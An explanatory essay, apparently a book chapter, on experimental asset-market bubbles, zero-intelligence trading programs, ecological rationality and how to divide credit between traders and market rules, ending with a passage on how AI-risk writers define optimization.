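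Some market-wide results depend on how traders behave, even in simulations that use random traders. In *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce an influential 2016 simulation by Wah and Wellman, in which mostly random traders bought and sold a security on one or two exchanges. In the original, splitting trade between two exchanges had mixed effects. The replication found that many of the original conclusions depended on the exact form of a "greedy strategy", a rule for taking a good price at once. Under a different reading of that rule, a second exchange shortened the time to trade in every experiment and made traders better off in most.

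## Why do asset markets under the same rules produce bubbles?

Random-order models predict the bid-ask spread, but not whether a share's price matches its value. Checking that requires knowing the value. In an experiment published in 1988, Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams knew it because they had invented the share and fixed the odds of its payments. They let people trade it in a computerized double auction. Under similar rules, Smith's students had found the competitive price within a few periods, but this time prices often rose far above the share's value.

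### A share with a known value

*Asset Price Bubbles and Crashes with Near-Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Duffy and Ünver, 2004) describes one version of the experiment, in which nine people trade for 15 periods of four minutes each. Everyone starts with some cash and some shares, can both buy and sell, and keeps their holdings from one period to the next. After each period, every share pays the same random dividend, which averages 12 cents. After the last period, the experimenter buys back each share for $1.80.

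At the start of period t, a share still has 16 − t dividends to pay, so its fundamental value, the expected sum of its remaining payments, is

V = 0.12 × (16 − t) + 1.80.

| Period | Dividends still to come | Fundamental value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | $3.60 |
| 2 | 14 | $3.48 |
| 8 | 8 | $2.76 |
| 15 | 1 | $1.92 |

The traders did not even have to do this calculation, since their screens displayed the value in every period.

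Some people started with three shares and $2.25, others with two shares and $5.85 or one share and $9.45, and each bundle was worth $13.05. Since a share pays the same to everyone who holds it, there are no gains from trade, except perhaps between people who feel differently about risk. If someone sells a share for $5.00 in period 8, the seller gains $2.24 on average and the buyer loses the same amount. Allocative efficiency, on which random traders had done so well, therefore can't measure how well this market works, and only prices can.

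In theory, people should trade little, and prices should fall by 12 cents per period. In the sessions with newcomers, each share changed hands about seven times. Prices typically started below fundamental value, rose past it, stayed high for several periods while the value kept falling, and often crashed shortly before the end. Smith, Suchanek and Williams reported a bubble followed by a crash in 14 of their 22 markets.

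They also found that in two of the three newcomer sessions with this design, the price tended to rise after a period with more bids than asks. For every ten extra bids, the next change in the average price was about 38 cents higher in one session and 29 cents higher in the other. If people cared only about fundamental value, the number of bids would make no difference. Smith and his colleagues read the extra bids as a sign that people hoped to sell at a higher price later.

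### What experience changes

Bubbles become smaller and rarer when the same people trade in these markets again. The most reliable remedy experimenters had found by 2001 was to use traders who had already taken part in at least two such markets.

This kind of learning is slow because of how the market is built. In Smith's early experiments, a seller who had sold too cheaply could correct the mistake a few minutes later. In the asset market, all 15 periods make up one rise and one crash, so someone who buys at the top can't apply the lesson until the next session.

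Martin Dufwenberg, Tobias Lindqvist and Evan Moore asked in 2005 whether a few experienced traders would be enough to prevent large bubbles, since real markets always contain some beginners. Their groups of six traded in three markets. Before the fourth, the experimenters replaced two or four of the six with newcomers. Bubbles remained small even when only two experienced traders were left. This is encouraging, but those two had gained their experience in the same market they were now trading in.

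In a study published in 2008, Reshmaan Hussam, David Porter and Smith let people trade until prices settled near fundamental value, then sharply increased both the cash in the market and the uncertainty of the dividends. The bubble came back, but bubbles tended to shrink again when people repeated the new market several times. People apparently learn how a particular market behaves more than they learn that a share is worth its dividends.

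Professional experience also helps, but it does not prevent bubbles. In a study published in 2020, Utz Weitzel and colleagues ran 116 markets with 412 financial professionals and 502 students. Markets of professionals still produced bubbles when the experimenters gave traders a lot of cash at the start or added more along the way, but their prices were closer to fundamental value than the students' prices. In mixed markets, the professionals had a steadying effect.

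### Bubbles without resale

Smith, Suchanek and Williams had a natural explanation for the bubbles in their experiments. A trader who knows that a share is worth $2.76 may still pay $4.00 for it if they expect to sell it later for $4.50. This can happen even when every trader understands the dividends perfectly, as long as they doubt that the others do.

Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative bubbles in experimental asset markets*, tested the explanation by making resale impossible, since buyers could only buy and sellers could only sell. Four buyers started with $24 each and no shares, and four sellers started with 20 shares each and no cash. A share paid either 6.67 or 13.33 cents after each of twelve periods, with no final buy-back.

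A buyer who pays $1.00 for a share in period 6 will receive seven more dividends, worth 70 cents on average and 93 cents at most. The buyer cannot resell the share and will therefore lose at least 7 cents. Yet Duffy and Ünver report that 39 percent of the shares traded in these markets sold for more than the highest total they could pay in dividends, and another 17 percent sold for less than the lowest.

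Lei, Noussair and Plott concluded that participants were making mistakes, and that the bubbles could be explained without assuming that participants doubted each other's rationality. They also suspected that people traded out of boredom, because trading was the only thing to do during a two-hour session. They did not claim that nobody speculates when resale is possible.

Tucker and Xu (2024), in *Nonspeculative bubbles revisited*, repeated the no-resale design and also found bubbles, but they argue that the design itself pushes prices up. It might do so because buyers who think prices are too high can only hold their cash, and owners who sell cannot use the proceeds to buy shares back when they become cheap.

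### Confusion or speculation?

Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl suggested in 2012 that people buy at absurd prices by mistake because the share's falling value confuses them. Most people expect a share to keep its value or grow, but the share in these experiments loses some value with every dividend. In a questionnaire, many of their subjects indicated that they expected a constant value. When Kirchler and colleagues described the same asset as the stock of a gold mine with limited reserves, prices came much closer to fundamental value.

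They also varied the ratio of cash to the value of the shares. Prices were inaccurate whenever the shares' value fell, but they were generally too high only if the cash ratio also rose. In the nine-person market above, the ratio rises steeply. The traders start with $52.65 in cash and 18 shares worth $64.80, or 81 cents of cash per dollar of shares. By the last period, dividends have on average raised the cash to $82.89 while the value of the shares has dropped to $34.56, which makes $2.40 of cash per dollar of shares.

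A falling fundamental value only partly explains bubbles. Charles Noussair, Stéphane Robin and Bernard Ruffieux held the value constant by using dividends that were sometimes negative and averaged zero, and they still found bubbles in four of eight sessions.

Training people also reduces bubbles. It could do this by clearing up their own confusion or by letting them know that everyone else has been trained. Stephen Cheung, Morten Hedegaard and Stefan Palan separated the two effects in 2014 and found that it matters whether traders know that the others understand the dividends. Training may therefore work partly by removing the hope of finding someone foolish enough to buy at a higher price.

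To isolate the hope of reselling at a profit, Tucker and Xu (2024), in *Motivations to speculate are the driving forces in experimental asset market bubbles*, kept the original market but taxed resale profits at 100 percent. Someone who bought a share for 200 francs (the laboratory currency) and sold it for 300 paid the extra 100 in tax. Dividends were tax-free, and people could sell the shares they started with at any price without being taxed. Confused traders could therefore still buy at whatever price they liked, and the original owners could still profit by selling to them.

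Each share paid an average of 24 francs per period for 15 periods, so its fundamental value fell from 360 francs to 24 and averaged 192. The table compares the taxed markets with ordinary ones and the two no-resale designs. The gap is the average distance between price and fundamental value. All figures are for the median market.

| Market | Sessions | Gap, as a share of the average value | Gap in francs | Trades per share |
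|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 | 80% | 154 | 4.1 |
| Resale profits taxed away | 9 | 24% | 46 | 2.2 |
| No resale | 9 | 96% | 184 | 1.0 |
| No resale, with a second market for another good | 9 | 210% | 403 | 0.7 |

The tax got rid of most of the bubble. The average price in the taxed markets never went above the highest total a share could still pay, but in the ordinary markets it did in the last third of the session. The bottom row is also evidence against the boredom explanation, because a second market gave people something else to do and prices were further off than in any other row. Lei, Noussair and Plott had found the opposite, that a second market made bubbles less likely.

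Tucker and Xu had given everyone a short reasoning test beforehand. In the taxed markets, the highest scorers bid about 90 francs less than the lowest scorers, while in the no-resale markets the two groups bid about the same. Prices were still somewhat inflated in four of the nine taxed markets, where the people who paid more for a share than it could ever pay out tended to have low scores. So some traders were still confused, but their confusion couldn't sustain a bubble without others who knew better and hoped to resell.

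Tucker and Xu's evidence supports the claim that when people can resell, most of the bubble depends on the profit they hope to make by reselling. It does not support their stronger conclusion that speculation is necessary for bubbles, since the largest gaps in their table come from markets in which nobody could speculate. The tax may also have had other effects. For example, the screen showed traders the price above which their next sale would be taxed, which could have made them think harder about what they were paying.

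### Random traders that blow a bubble

Gode and Sunder's ZI-C programs cannot produce a bubble in a share that has the same fundamental value for everyone. Buyers never bid above that value and sellers never ask below it, so they can trade only at that value. To see whether nearly mindless traders could produce a bubble, Duffy and Ünver dropped this no-loss constraint. Traders in their model need only enough cash to pay for a share, or a share to sell.

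They then added three things to pure randomness.

1. **A wide range.** The random part of each bid or ask, u, lies anywhere between zero and 4.08 times the current fundamental value.
2. **An anchor.** Traders mix this random number with the previous period's average price, P, so that each bid or ask is 0.152u + 0.848P. For the first period, P is zero.
3. **A growing urge to sell.** The chance that a trader whose turn it is will act as a buyer starts near one half and falls to about one quarter by period 15.

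Duffy and Ünver call this last assumption weak foresight, because it reflects some awareness that the market will end. They chose the numbers to make the average price and the number of trades in each period as close as possible to those in the experiments of Smith, Suchanek and Williams.

The anchor makes prices start too low. In period 1, u averages half of 4.08 × 3.60, or $7.35, and the anchor is zero, so the average order is 0.152 × 7.35, or $1.12. If trades take place at the average order price, the anchor in period 2 is $1.12, and the average order is 0.152 × 7.11 + 0.848 × 1.12, or $2.03. The next two prices are $2.76 and $3.35. Fundamental value has dropped to $3.24 by period 4, so the price rises above it in that period.

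The anchor keeps pulling prices up for a while, even though the random numbers shrink along with the fundamental value. Later, the shrinking range of random numbers and the surplus of sellers bring prices back down. In the simulations, prices started 69 percent below fundamental value and were eventually about $1.30 above it.

| Change to the model | Effect |
|---|---|
| Restore the no-loss constraint | All trades at fundamental value |
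| Limit the random part to twice the fundamental value | Prices move towards fundamental value |
| Remove the anchor | Prices start too high and fall, without first rising |
| Remove the growing urge to sell | Prices still rise and fall, but go higher, and trading does not slow down |

Duffy and Ünver chose the limit in the second row, 4.08 times the fundamental value, to fit the data. With that limit, the random part averages about twice what a share is worth. The model explains why prices start low, rise and then fall, but the overpricing itself comes from the chosen limit.

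Duffy and Ünver fitted the model to one experiment, so a better test is how well it does in others. The next table gives the amplitude of the price swings, which is the largest gap between price and fundamental value minus the smallest, each as a share of the fundamental value at the time.

| Experiment | Trades per share: model, people | Amplitude: model, people |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, used for fitting | 6.9, 7.0 | 1.35, 1.38 |
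| One payment at the very end | 7.4, 5.6 | 1.17, 0.78 |
| Constant fundamental value | 1.4, 4.2 | 1.07, 0.52 |
| No resale, model fitted again | 0.9, 0.8 | 3.63, 3.48 |

Duffy and Ünver's model closely matches the experiments they fitted it to, but it matches others much less well. When the asset's value was constant, 95 of 100 simulated markets had a bubble, compared with half of the human markets. Even in the refitted no-resale market, 79 percent of the simulated trades were at prices above the highest possible payout, twice the share in the human markets.

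The model did reproduce one pattern that Duffy and Ünver had not fitted it to match. Ten extra bids in one period went with a price change 33 cents higher in the next, between the 29 and 38 cents found for human traders. Smith and his colleagues had interpreted this link as a sign that people hoped for resale profits, but the programs produce a bubble without ever buying in order to sell. A bubble therefore doesn't prove that traders are speculating, just as an efficient market doesn't prove that they are rational.

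The programs also never learn, so the model can't explain why experienced people stop producing bubbles, as Duffy and Ünver acknowledge. For a market with no fixed end, in which the asset has a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, the model predicts that prices will climb to about twice the asset's value and stay there without crashing. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt ran a similar market with people in 1993. Prices approached fundamental value slowly in some sessions, and in others they stayed above or below it for long stretches.

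### Goods that people can sell again

Smith's early markets were for goods that buyers used up at the end of each period, and prices there converged reliably. Some economists think this is the key difference from asset markets, where people can resell what they buy. Economists can test this idea by allowing resale in a market for ordinary goods.

In theory, resale could correct every mistake given enough time, but people don't use it that way. John Dickhaut and colleagues found in 2012 that markets with resale were less efficient and had far more trades than markets without it. Koji Kotani and colleagues reported similar results in 2019 and also found prices away from equilibrium.

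Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, ran double auctions for a good whose supply changed at random every period. Each auction had 8 to 12 traders, who all valued their first unit at 275, their second at 225 and so on, down to 25 for the sixth and nothing for further units. Each period, every trader received a random number of units and could then buy, sell and resell.

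If one trader receives two units and another receives eight, the first should buy three from the second. Those units are worth 175, 125 and 75 to the buyer and 25, 0 and 0 to the seller, so the trades produce a gain of 350. A third trader who receives five units, the average, has nothing to gain from buying a unit to keep or selling one for good at any price in the equilibrium range, between 25 and 75. But that trader can still try to profit by buying a unit at 40 and reselling it at 60.

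Many people resold what they had bought. Those with little or nothing to gain in equilibrium did most of the reselling, and made modest profits at the expense of those with the most to gain. Average efficiency started at 65 to 85 percent, well below the usual figure for double auctions, and rose as people gained experience. The extra trades went along with lower efficiency when the possible gains were small, but did no visible harm when they were large.

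Prices, however, came close to equilibrium within each period. Duffy (2004) describes a simulation with a similar result in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*. When Bosch-Domènech and Sunder let the random middlemen in their linked markets build up inventories, the number of trades grew and efficiency fell, but prices stayed close to equilibrium.

So resale by itself mostly creates unnecessary trades, but it seems to be dangerous for prices when the final payoff is far away. In Sherstyuk and colleagues' market, every unit had to go within minutes to someone who had a use for it, at a value set in the schedule, so a speculator left holding a unit found out almost at once what it was worth. A share in the bubble experiments also has a final value, but for most of the session a buyer can make or lose much more on the next price than on the next dividend. The boundary is not sharp,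 though, because Lei, Noussair and Plott's buyers overpaid even when they could not resell, and prices also went wrong in Kotani and colleagues' market for ordinary goods.

Bubbles also appeared when a firm's profits determined the dividends. In *Bubbles, Crashes and Endogenous Uncertainty in Linked Asset and Product Markets*, the shares belonged to a laboratory firm that sold a product in a second market.

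### Biased traders and correct prices

Asset markets can produce accurate prices even when traders reason poorly. In 1996 Karim Jamal and Sunder published simulations of double auctions for an asset with an uncertain payoff. Bayes's rule is the correct way to estimate such a payoff from new evidence, because it combines the evidence with how likely each outcome was beforehand. The simulated traders instead used rules of thumb of the kind that lead people to biased estimates in psychological experiments, but prices still came close to those predicted for traders who apply Bayes's rule.

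Suppose a share pays 100 if a firm is good and nothing if it is bad, and one firm in five is good. Good firms get a favorable report 80 percent of the time, and bad firms 20 percent of the time. A firm with a favorable report is equally likely to be good or bad, because 0.2 × 0.8 equals 0.8 × 0.2, so its share is worth 50. Many people neglect how rare good firms are and would estimate the chance that the firm is good at 80 percent, so they would value the share at 80.

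Repetition can correct this mistake. Suppose a trader starts with an estimate of 80 and, each time a share with a favorable report pays out, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the payment. After 20 payments, the estimate will on average be 50 + 30 × 0.9²⁰, or about 54, which is close to the 50 given by Bayes's rule even though the trader doesn't know the rule.

Duffy and Ünver's programs adjust in a similar way, but towards the last price instead of the last payment, so a price that is too high leads them to bid high again. People in a bubble market are in much the same position, since they learn little from a dividend of a few cents while prices are moving by dollars. The price and the payments converge only when the market ends, which may be why people stop causing crashes only after they have been through one or two.

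## How should credit be divided between a mind and its environment?

Smith's subjects reached the competitive price within a few periods when they traded goods, but pushed prices far above value when they traded shares. The auction and the kind of people taking part were nearly the same both times, so neither alone can explain the difference.

In 1990 Herbert Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the mental capacity of the person doing it as the other. Someone who can hold seven digits in mind will dial a seven-digit phone number correctly but get a twelve-digit number wrong. Their memory is equally limited in both cases, but the limit affects their behavior only when the number is too long.

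### An ant on a beach

Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, describes an ant walking home across a beach. The ant has only a rough sense of where home lies and turns to get around pebbles and small dunes as it meets them, so the twists that make its path look complicated come from the beach. Simon suggested that people, too, are quite simple as behaving systems, and that much of the complexity in what they do reflects their surroundings, in which he included their long-term memory.

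Another ant would leave a similar path on the same beach, and the same ant would walk nearly straight across a lawn. But the beach doesn't explain why the path ends at the nest, since a creature with no sense of home would wander off. So the ant's share of the credit depends on which feature of the path we want to explain. Similarly, the auction rules explain much of the random traders' efficiency, but not why people's prices are so much steadier than random traders' prices.

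According to *Models of Environment* (2016), philosophers who think that the mind extends beyond the skull adopted Simon's ant as a classic example, but Simon himself kept building models of what happens inside the mind. The chapter explains his choice by noting that a mind's inner architecture stays the same across environments and limits how well it can adapt to any of them. Learning about that architecture therefore requires observing the same mind in more than one environment.

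### Studying a market without its members

Sunder (2002), in *Markets as Artifacts*, argues that a science of markets need not rest on a science of individual behavior, because markets are human artifacts. He took from Simon the idea that people can understand a thing they have made without knowing much about its parts. He quotes Simon's remark that scientists have built their theories "from the roof down to the yet unconstructed foundations". If the foundations had to come first, Simon joked, the safety of bridges might depend on the Eightfold Way, a scheme physicists use to classify subatomic particles.

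Sunder's main evidence is that allocative efficiency hardly varied with individual behavior in the 1990s simulations. Tubaro reports that Sunder also relied on a theorem that Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s, which implies that total demand can follow almost any pattern even if every consumer maximizes utility. The two results suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for an orderly market. Mousavi and Sunder (2023) extend the idea to organizations, where outcomes may arise from the structure even if no member has a strategy, and may persist when members change their behavior.

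Simon's wording limits how much credit can go to the environment. He wrote that a theory of one level needs only a very approximate description of the level below, but that is still some description. An engineer can ignore subatomic particles but has to know how strong steel is. For the double auction, the approximate description is that traders refuse to trade at a loss and try again after an unlucky price. Removing either condition sharply reduces efficiency.

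The independence also has to be checked for each outcome. Sunder now writes that some market outcomes are sensitive to trader intelligence while others are not. Tubaro argues that random choice could stand in for traders' behavior only because Gode and Sunder studied a single good in a competitive market. She thinks that if either condition were missing, a model would need traders who make more complex choices.

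### Order that nobody planned

In his Nobel lecture, Smith distinguishes constructivist from ecological rationality. Constructivist rationality is deliberate reasoning used to plan an action or design a rule. Ecological rationality is the order in practices, norms and institutions that grew out of people's interactions without anyone designing it. One of his examples is the deregulation of American airlines in the late 1970s. Economists had reasoned their way to the policy without predicting that airlines would start routing passengers through hubs.

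In Smith's account, people keep inventing new rules and plans by reasoning, and experience determines which survive. Exchanges ran double auctions long before any economist tried to explain why they work. According to *Behavioral Economics Research and The Foundations of Economics*, economists and psychologists are reluctant to accept that naive people can reach socially good results without understanding the whole system. The article cites Gode and Sunder's traders as evidence that some of a market's rationality is "encapsulated in the institution".

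In *Simple Heuristics That Make Us Smart* (1999), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the cognitive scientist Peter Todd and their research group use "ecological rationality" more narrowly, to describe heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ignores part of the available information, and they call it ecologically rational when it suits the environment in which a person uses it.

### Take the best

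One of these heuristics is called "take the best". Suppose you have to guess which of two German cities has more inhabitants. You know a few facts about each, which psychologists call cues. The heuristic has three steps.

1. Start with the most reliable cue. In a set of 83 cities that Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein studied in 1996, this might be a team in the top football league. When only one of two cities had such a team, it was the larger one 87 percent of the time.
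2. If the cue favors one city, choose that city and stop.
3. If it doesn't, go to the next most reliable cue, such as a stop on the intercity railway (78 percent) or being a state capital (77 percent). If no cue is left, guess.

If one city has a football team and the other has a railway stop and a state government, the heuristic picks the city with the team without using the other cues.

The usual statistical method is multiple regression, which gives each cue a weight and adds up the weights. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the methods on 20 data sets, with subjects from house prices to professors' salaries. They used half of each set to find the order or weights of the cues and the other half to test the predictions. They also tried a rule that counts the cues in favor of each option.

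| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on the first half | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Count the cues | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the first half of the data best but predicted the new half worst, because with few cases and many cues, some of its weights reflected chance patterns in the sample. The heuristic's three-point lead is small, however, and ordinary regression is a weak benchmark when data are scarce. A careful statistician would shrink the weights towards zero, and more data would make them reliable even without shrinkage. Still, the result shows that ignoring information can leave predictions no worse, or even improve them.

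An artificial example shows precisely what "suiting the environment" can mean. Three yes-or-no cues determine a city's size, and there is one city for each of the eight combinations of cues. In one environment the cues add 4, 2 and 1 to the size, so the first outweighs the other two together. In the other, each cue adds 1. The table gives the share of pairs of cities of unequal size that each rule gets right.

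| | Cues worth 4, 2 and 1 | Cues worth 1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 100% | 95% |
| Count the cues | 86% | 100% |

The take-the-best rule never fails in the first environment, because no combination of later cues can outweigh an earlier one. In the second, it fails on one pair out of 22, when a city with only the first cue is compared with a city with the other two. We can't say which rule is smarter without specifying the environment.

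### Where the surroundings leave little choice

The philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn reached a related conclusion in a 1994 article, summarized in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn* (Protevi, 2016). They argue that explanations that assume rational choice often rest on factors outside the person, whereas most philosophers took them to be about the beliefs and desires that cause people to act. If someone's position leaves few workable options, an observer can infer their interests from that position and predict what they will do, whatever they are thinking.

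Their standard case is the firm. Economic theory predicts that firms in a competitive market maximize profit, but one manager may want money, another prestige and a third just to keep the business alive. The firms that survive still behave alike. Similarly, peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risk because of their situation. Rational-choice theory, they write, is "most credible under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". Its successes are therefore poor evidence about how people think when they have more room to choose.

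Satz and Ferejohn do not deny that mental states exist or cause actions, and they require any structural explanation to be compatible with at least one account of what individuals do. In a later article, Ferejohn and Satz allow that the assumption that one mechanism produces action in every context may hold only for certain kinds of choice.

The bubble experiments are consistent with the idea that psychology matters more where constraints are loose. In Smith's markets for goods, the cards left traders little room for error. In the share markets, only cash limited what people could pay, and prices depended on their expectations and experience.

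The philosopher Andy Clark makes a similar argument about thought in general. *Economic Reason* (Clark, 1997) describes human reason as a repeated process of adapting, under great time pressure, to external structures. *Economic Reasoning and Interaction in Socially Extended Market Institutions* (Gallagher, Mastrogiorgio and Petracca, 2019) traces how he applies this to markets. Pencil and paper let people do sums they could not do in their heads. Clark calls such outside help scaffolding, and he thinks institutions work the same way. When a firm's policies and customs are strong, and competition has selected them, its members become "interchangeable cogs in a larger machine". Random traders are the extreme case, since the market's scaffolding supplies nearly everything they lack.

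Clark expects standard economic theory to work better for firms than for consumers, whose choices have weaker scaffolding. Gallagher and colleagues disagree, because consumers also face a budget. Becker's work supports this point, since a budget alone was enough to make households that chose at random buy less when the price rose.

The critique *Being Where?* accepts that many kinds of thinking need external scaffolds but disputes that simple brains plus scaffolds are sufficient. In the auction, for instance, the rules alone were not enough to produce steady prices.

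### Swap one part and keep the other

All of these views imply a test in which researchers replace the agent but keep the rules, then replace the rules but keep the agent, and measure how much the outcome changes each time. Gode and Sunder changed the agents by putting people and programs in the same auction, and LiCalzi and colleagues kept the same random traders but changed the rule for cancelling orders.

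The result is easiest to read with all four combinations. The efficiencies in this table are invented.

| | Poor rules | Good rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent | 30% | 60% |
| Clever agent | 50% | 99% |

Together, the clever agent and the good rules add 69 points. If we count the agent first, it adds 20 points and the rules add the other 49. If we count the rules first, they add 30 and the agent adds 39. Nothing in the table favors either order. The separate contributions sum to 50 points, and the remaining 19 appear only when both are present.

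One solution is to average over the two orders, which gives 29.5 points to the agent and 39.5 to the rules. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings. It treats both sides alike, and the shares always add up to the total. But it splits the 19 shared points equally because of a convention about fairness, not because of evidence from the market.

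The size of the problem also depends on the units.

| Measure of the agent's contribution | Agent counted first | Agent counted last |
|---|---|---|
| Points of efficiency added | 20 | 39 |
| Factor by which efficiency grows | 1.67 | 1.65 |
| Share of the waste removed | 29% | 98% |

The three rows describe the same four markets but measure the agent's contribution differently. Expressed as a factor, the contribution is almost the same in either order, as if agent and rules worked independently. But the agent removes less than a third of the waste under poor rules and nearly all of it under good ones.

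The biologist Richard Lewontin made the underlying point about genes and environment in 1974. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can divide the credit by counting each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to divide the credit by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

More specific questions can still be answered without a general division of credit. If an exchange is stuck with poor rules, better traders add 20 points. If its rules are already good, better traders add 39. If it has neither good rules nor good traders and can make only one improvement, it should change the rules.

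A swap also gives evidence only about the agents tested. Gode and Sunder could replace people with ZI-C programs and lose almost no efficiency, but they could not do the same with ZI-U programs. The claim that the agent does not matter can therefore be true only for a particular range of agents and a particular outcome.

Swapping traders can help settle what counts as part of the agent. In Gode and Sunder's laboratory, the disputed refusal to trade at a loss stayed in place when people replaced programs, so there it was a rule. On a real exchange, a trader who refuses losses takes that habit with them when they leave, which supports Tubaro's view for ordinary markets.

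### Environments that minds make

An obvious objection is that minds can shape their environments. Kirsh, in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, points out that no creature can be good at very many tasks, so one that can redesign its surroundings has an advantage over one that can only adapt to them. He describes a task as a network of situations linked by possible actions. Adding or removing links can make success more likely without making anyone cleverer.

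While a high bid stands, the double auction's priority rule keeps a buyer with a low value from trading. The buyers need no insight for this to work, but whoever introduced the rule may have had some. Denzau and North (1994) argue similarly that the performance of whole economies depends on incentives, which depend on institutions, which depend on the mental models and ideologies that people share.

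This objection shifts some of the credit to other, earlier minds, but not to the traders, who may understand nothing about the rule they benefit from. If Smith is right that institutions can emerge without a designer, some of the credit may not belong to anyone's reasoning, even though people's choices produced the result.

Gallagher and colleagues argue that participants make the market by taking part in it, as when firms change prices to find out how rivals will react, or buyers haggle partly to build trust. They compare a market to a legal system, in which a lawyer's task makes sense only alongside those of judges and prosecutors. If they are right, we cannot replace the people and keep the institution, because the institution consists of what the people do.

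Replacing traders with random bidders can show what a market's rules contribute only if the rules stay in place after the replacement. In a bazaar where bargaining customs exist only as habits, the customs would disappear with the traders, and the test would not work. In a computerized auction, the software applies the same priority rule to whoever is connected. The clear results about random traders come from auctions of this kind, so we should be slow to extend them to markets that depend on trust.

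### Fit claimed after the fact

Any behavior that succeeds must in some sense have suited its surroundings. If "ecologically rational" means only this, it explains nothing. The claim that competition selects firms that act as if they maximized profit has the same problem. Gallagher and colleagues cite evidence that firms do not systematically do so, but a defender can always reply that competition was too weak in those cases.

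A claim of fit is informative only if researchers name the relevant feature of the environment in advance and predict where the behavior will fail. The example with three cues meets this standard, because take-the-best should win when each cue outweighs all later ones combined and lose to counting when the cues matter equally. The claim that random bidding suits the double auction also became testable once LiCalzi and colleagues identified repeated price draws as the important feature. Without repeated draws, random bidding did much worse.

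Smith's version is harder to test. A practice may survive because it works, because it benefits the people in charge, or because nobody has tried anything else. Its survival is a reason to look for a function, and laboratory experiments are a good way to do that because they can compare the old rule with a new one under the same values and costs.

### Skill that shows only under strain

Simon also explained why a swap can miss an agent's abilities. Two bridges of very different strength look the same in normal use, because each is just a level surface for traffic. We learn the properties of a bridge's materials only when it is overloaded. Similarly, an agent's behavior in an easy environment reflects the demands of the task, and the agent's own limits show only when the environment is hard.

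Smith's double auction with stable values and costs is an easy environment, where people and ZI-C programs are both so efficient that efficiency barely distinguishes them. Their prices clearly differed when Brewer and colleagues changed the values and costs without warning, because only people adjusted. Someone who had measured only efficiency under constant conditions would have concluded that the two kinds of trader were interchangeable.

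A fair swap therefore has to include changes during the experiment, such as new values or the sudden removal of a rule. It should also give the agents time to respond, because some skills are abilities to learn. Newcomers to a bubble market and people who have already traded in two of them hold the same shares under the same rules, but only the second group has experienced earlier crashes. A single session with newcomers could not show the effect of that experience.

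## Can optimization sit in a process and not in an agent?

Swapping traders and rules shows how much each contributes to an outcome, but not whether either was optimizing. Researchers who study AI risks have argued about what "optimizing" means, because developers now produce AI systems by automated search instead of writing their rules by hand. When such a system does well, it is unclear whether the system itself is optimizing for something or only the search was.

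Roughly, a process optimizes if, from many starting points, it reliably brings about states that rank high on some measure. Proposals for making this definition precise use different criteria, and they give different answers for a market of ZI-C traders.

### Counting the better outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed looking at the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky is an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. His measure takes all possible outcomes, counts those that rank at least as high as the one achieved, and expresses the ratio in bits:

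bits = log₂(all outcomes / outcomes at least as good).

An outcome in the top half scores one bit, and an outcome in the top thousandth about ten.

In the five-unit market, an outcome is a list of who ends up with the units. Each of the ten people can hold at most one, so there are 252 possible allocations. The table ranks them by total gain.

| Outcome | Total gain | Allocations at least as good | Bits |
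|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 15 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Hand-run period, ZI-C | 14 | 2 | 7.0 |
| Hand-run period, ZI-U | 5 | 87 | 1.5 |
| Nobody trades | 0 | 183 | 0.5 |

The last row shows a weakness in the score, which is half a bit even for a market in which nobody trades, because the sellers' initial holdings are better than some other allocations. The score depends on what we assume would have happened without optimization, and the table assumes that every allocation was equally likely. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this default distribution an explicit part of the comparison. If the default were that nobody trades, any gain would have probability zero and an infinite score.

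The score also grows with the number of possible outcomes. A hundred units can be distributed among 200 people in so many ways that reaching the single best allocation would score 196 bits, even if the traders were no cleverer than before.

In the discussion under *Measuring optimization power*, a reader asked Yudkowsky to compare outputting ten million identical bits with outputting ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Only two outputs solve the first task, so it scores 9,999,999 bits. Far more outputs solve the second, so it scores lower, even though writing a song is hard and a few lines of code can do the first task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because we see the short program at once. Someone who could only submit random outputs and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the song. His measure describes how rare a result is, and he thinks a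 measure of how impressive it is would have to build on that.

A rare outcome alone doesn't show what produced it. Yudkowsky would speak of an optimizer only if doing so shortens our description of what we observe and no better description leaves the optimizer out. We can describe a coin that always lands heads without saying it has a goal. Describing a system by its goals is most useful when we can't predict its steps but can predict a narrow final result.

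This criterion separates the ZI-C trader from the ZI-C market. "Draws a price between zero and its value" describes a buyer completely, and adding a goal would only make the description longer. In the market, nobody can predict who will trade next or at what price, but the buyers with values 10 and 8 will very likely each get a unit. "The units go to those who value them most" also stays true when the experimenter deals new cards. So on Yudkowsky's account, the market optimizes and the traders do not. He admits that this depends on the observer, since someone who could compute every random draw in advance would not need the shorter description of the market.

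### The bottle cap and the liver

One could also count a system as optimizing a goal if the goal is met much better than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018) gives two counterexamples.

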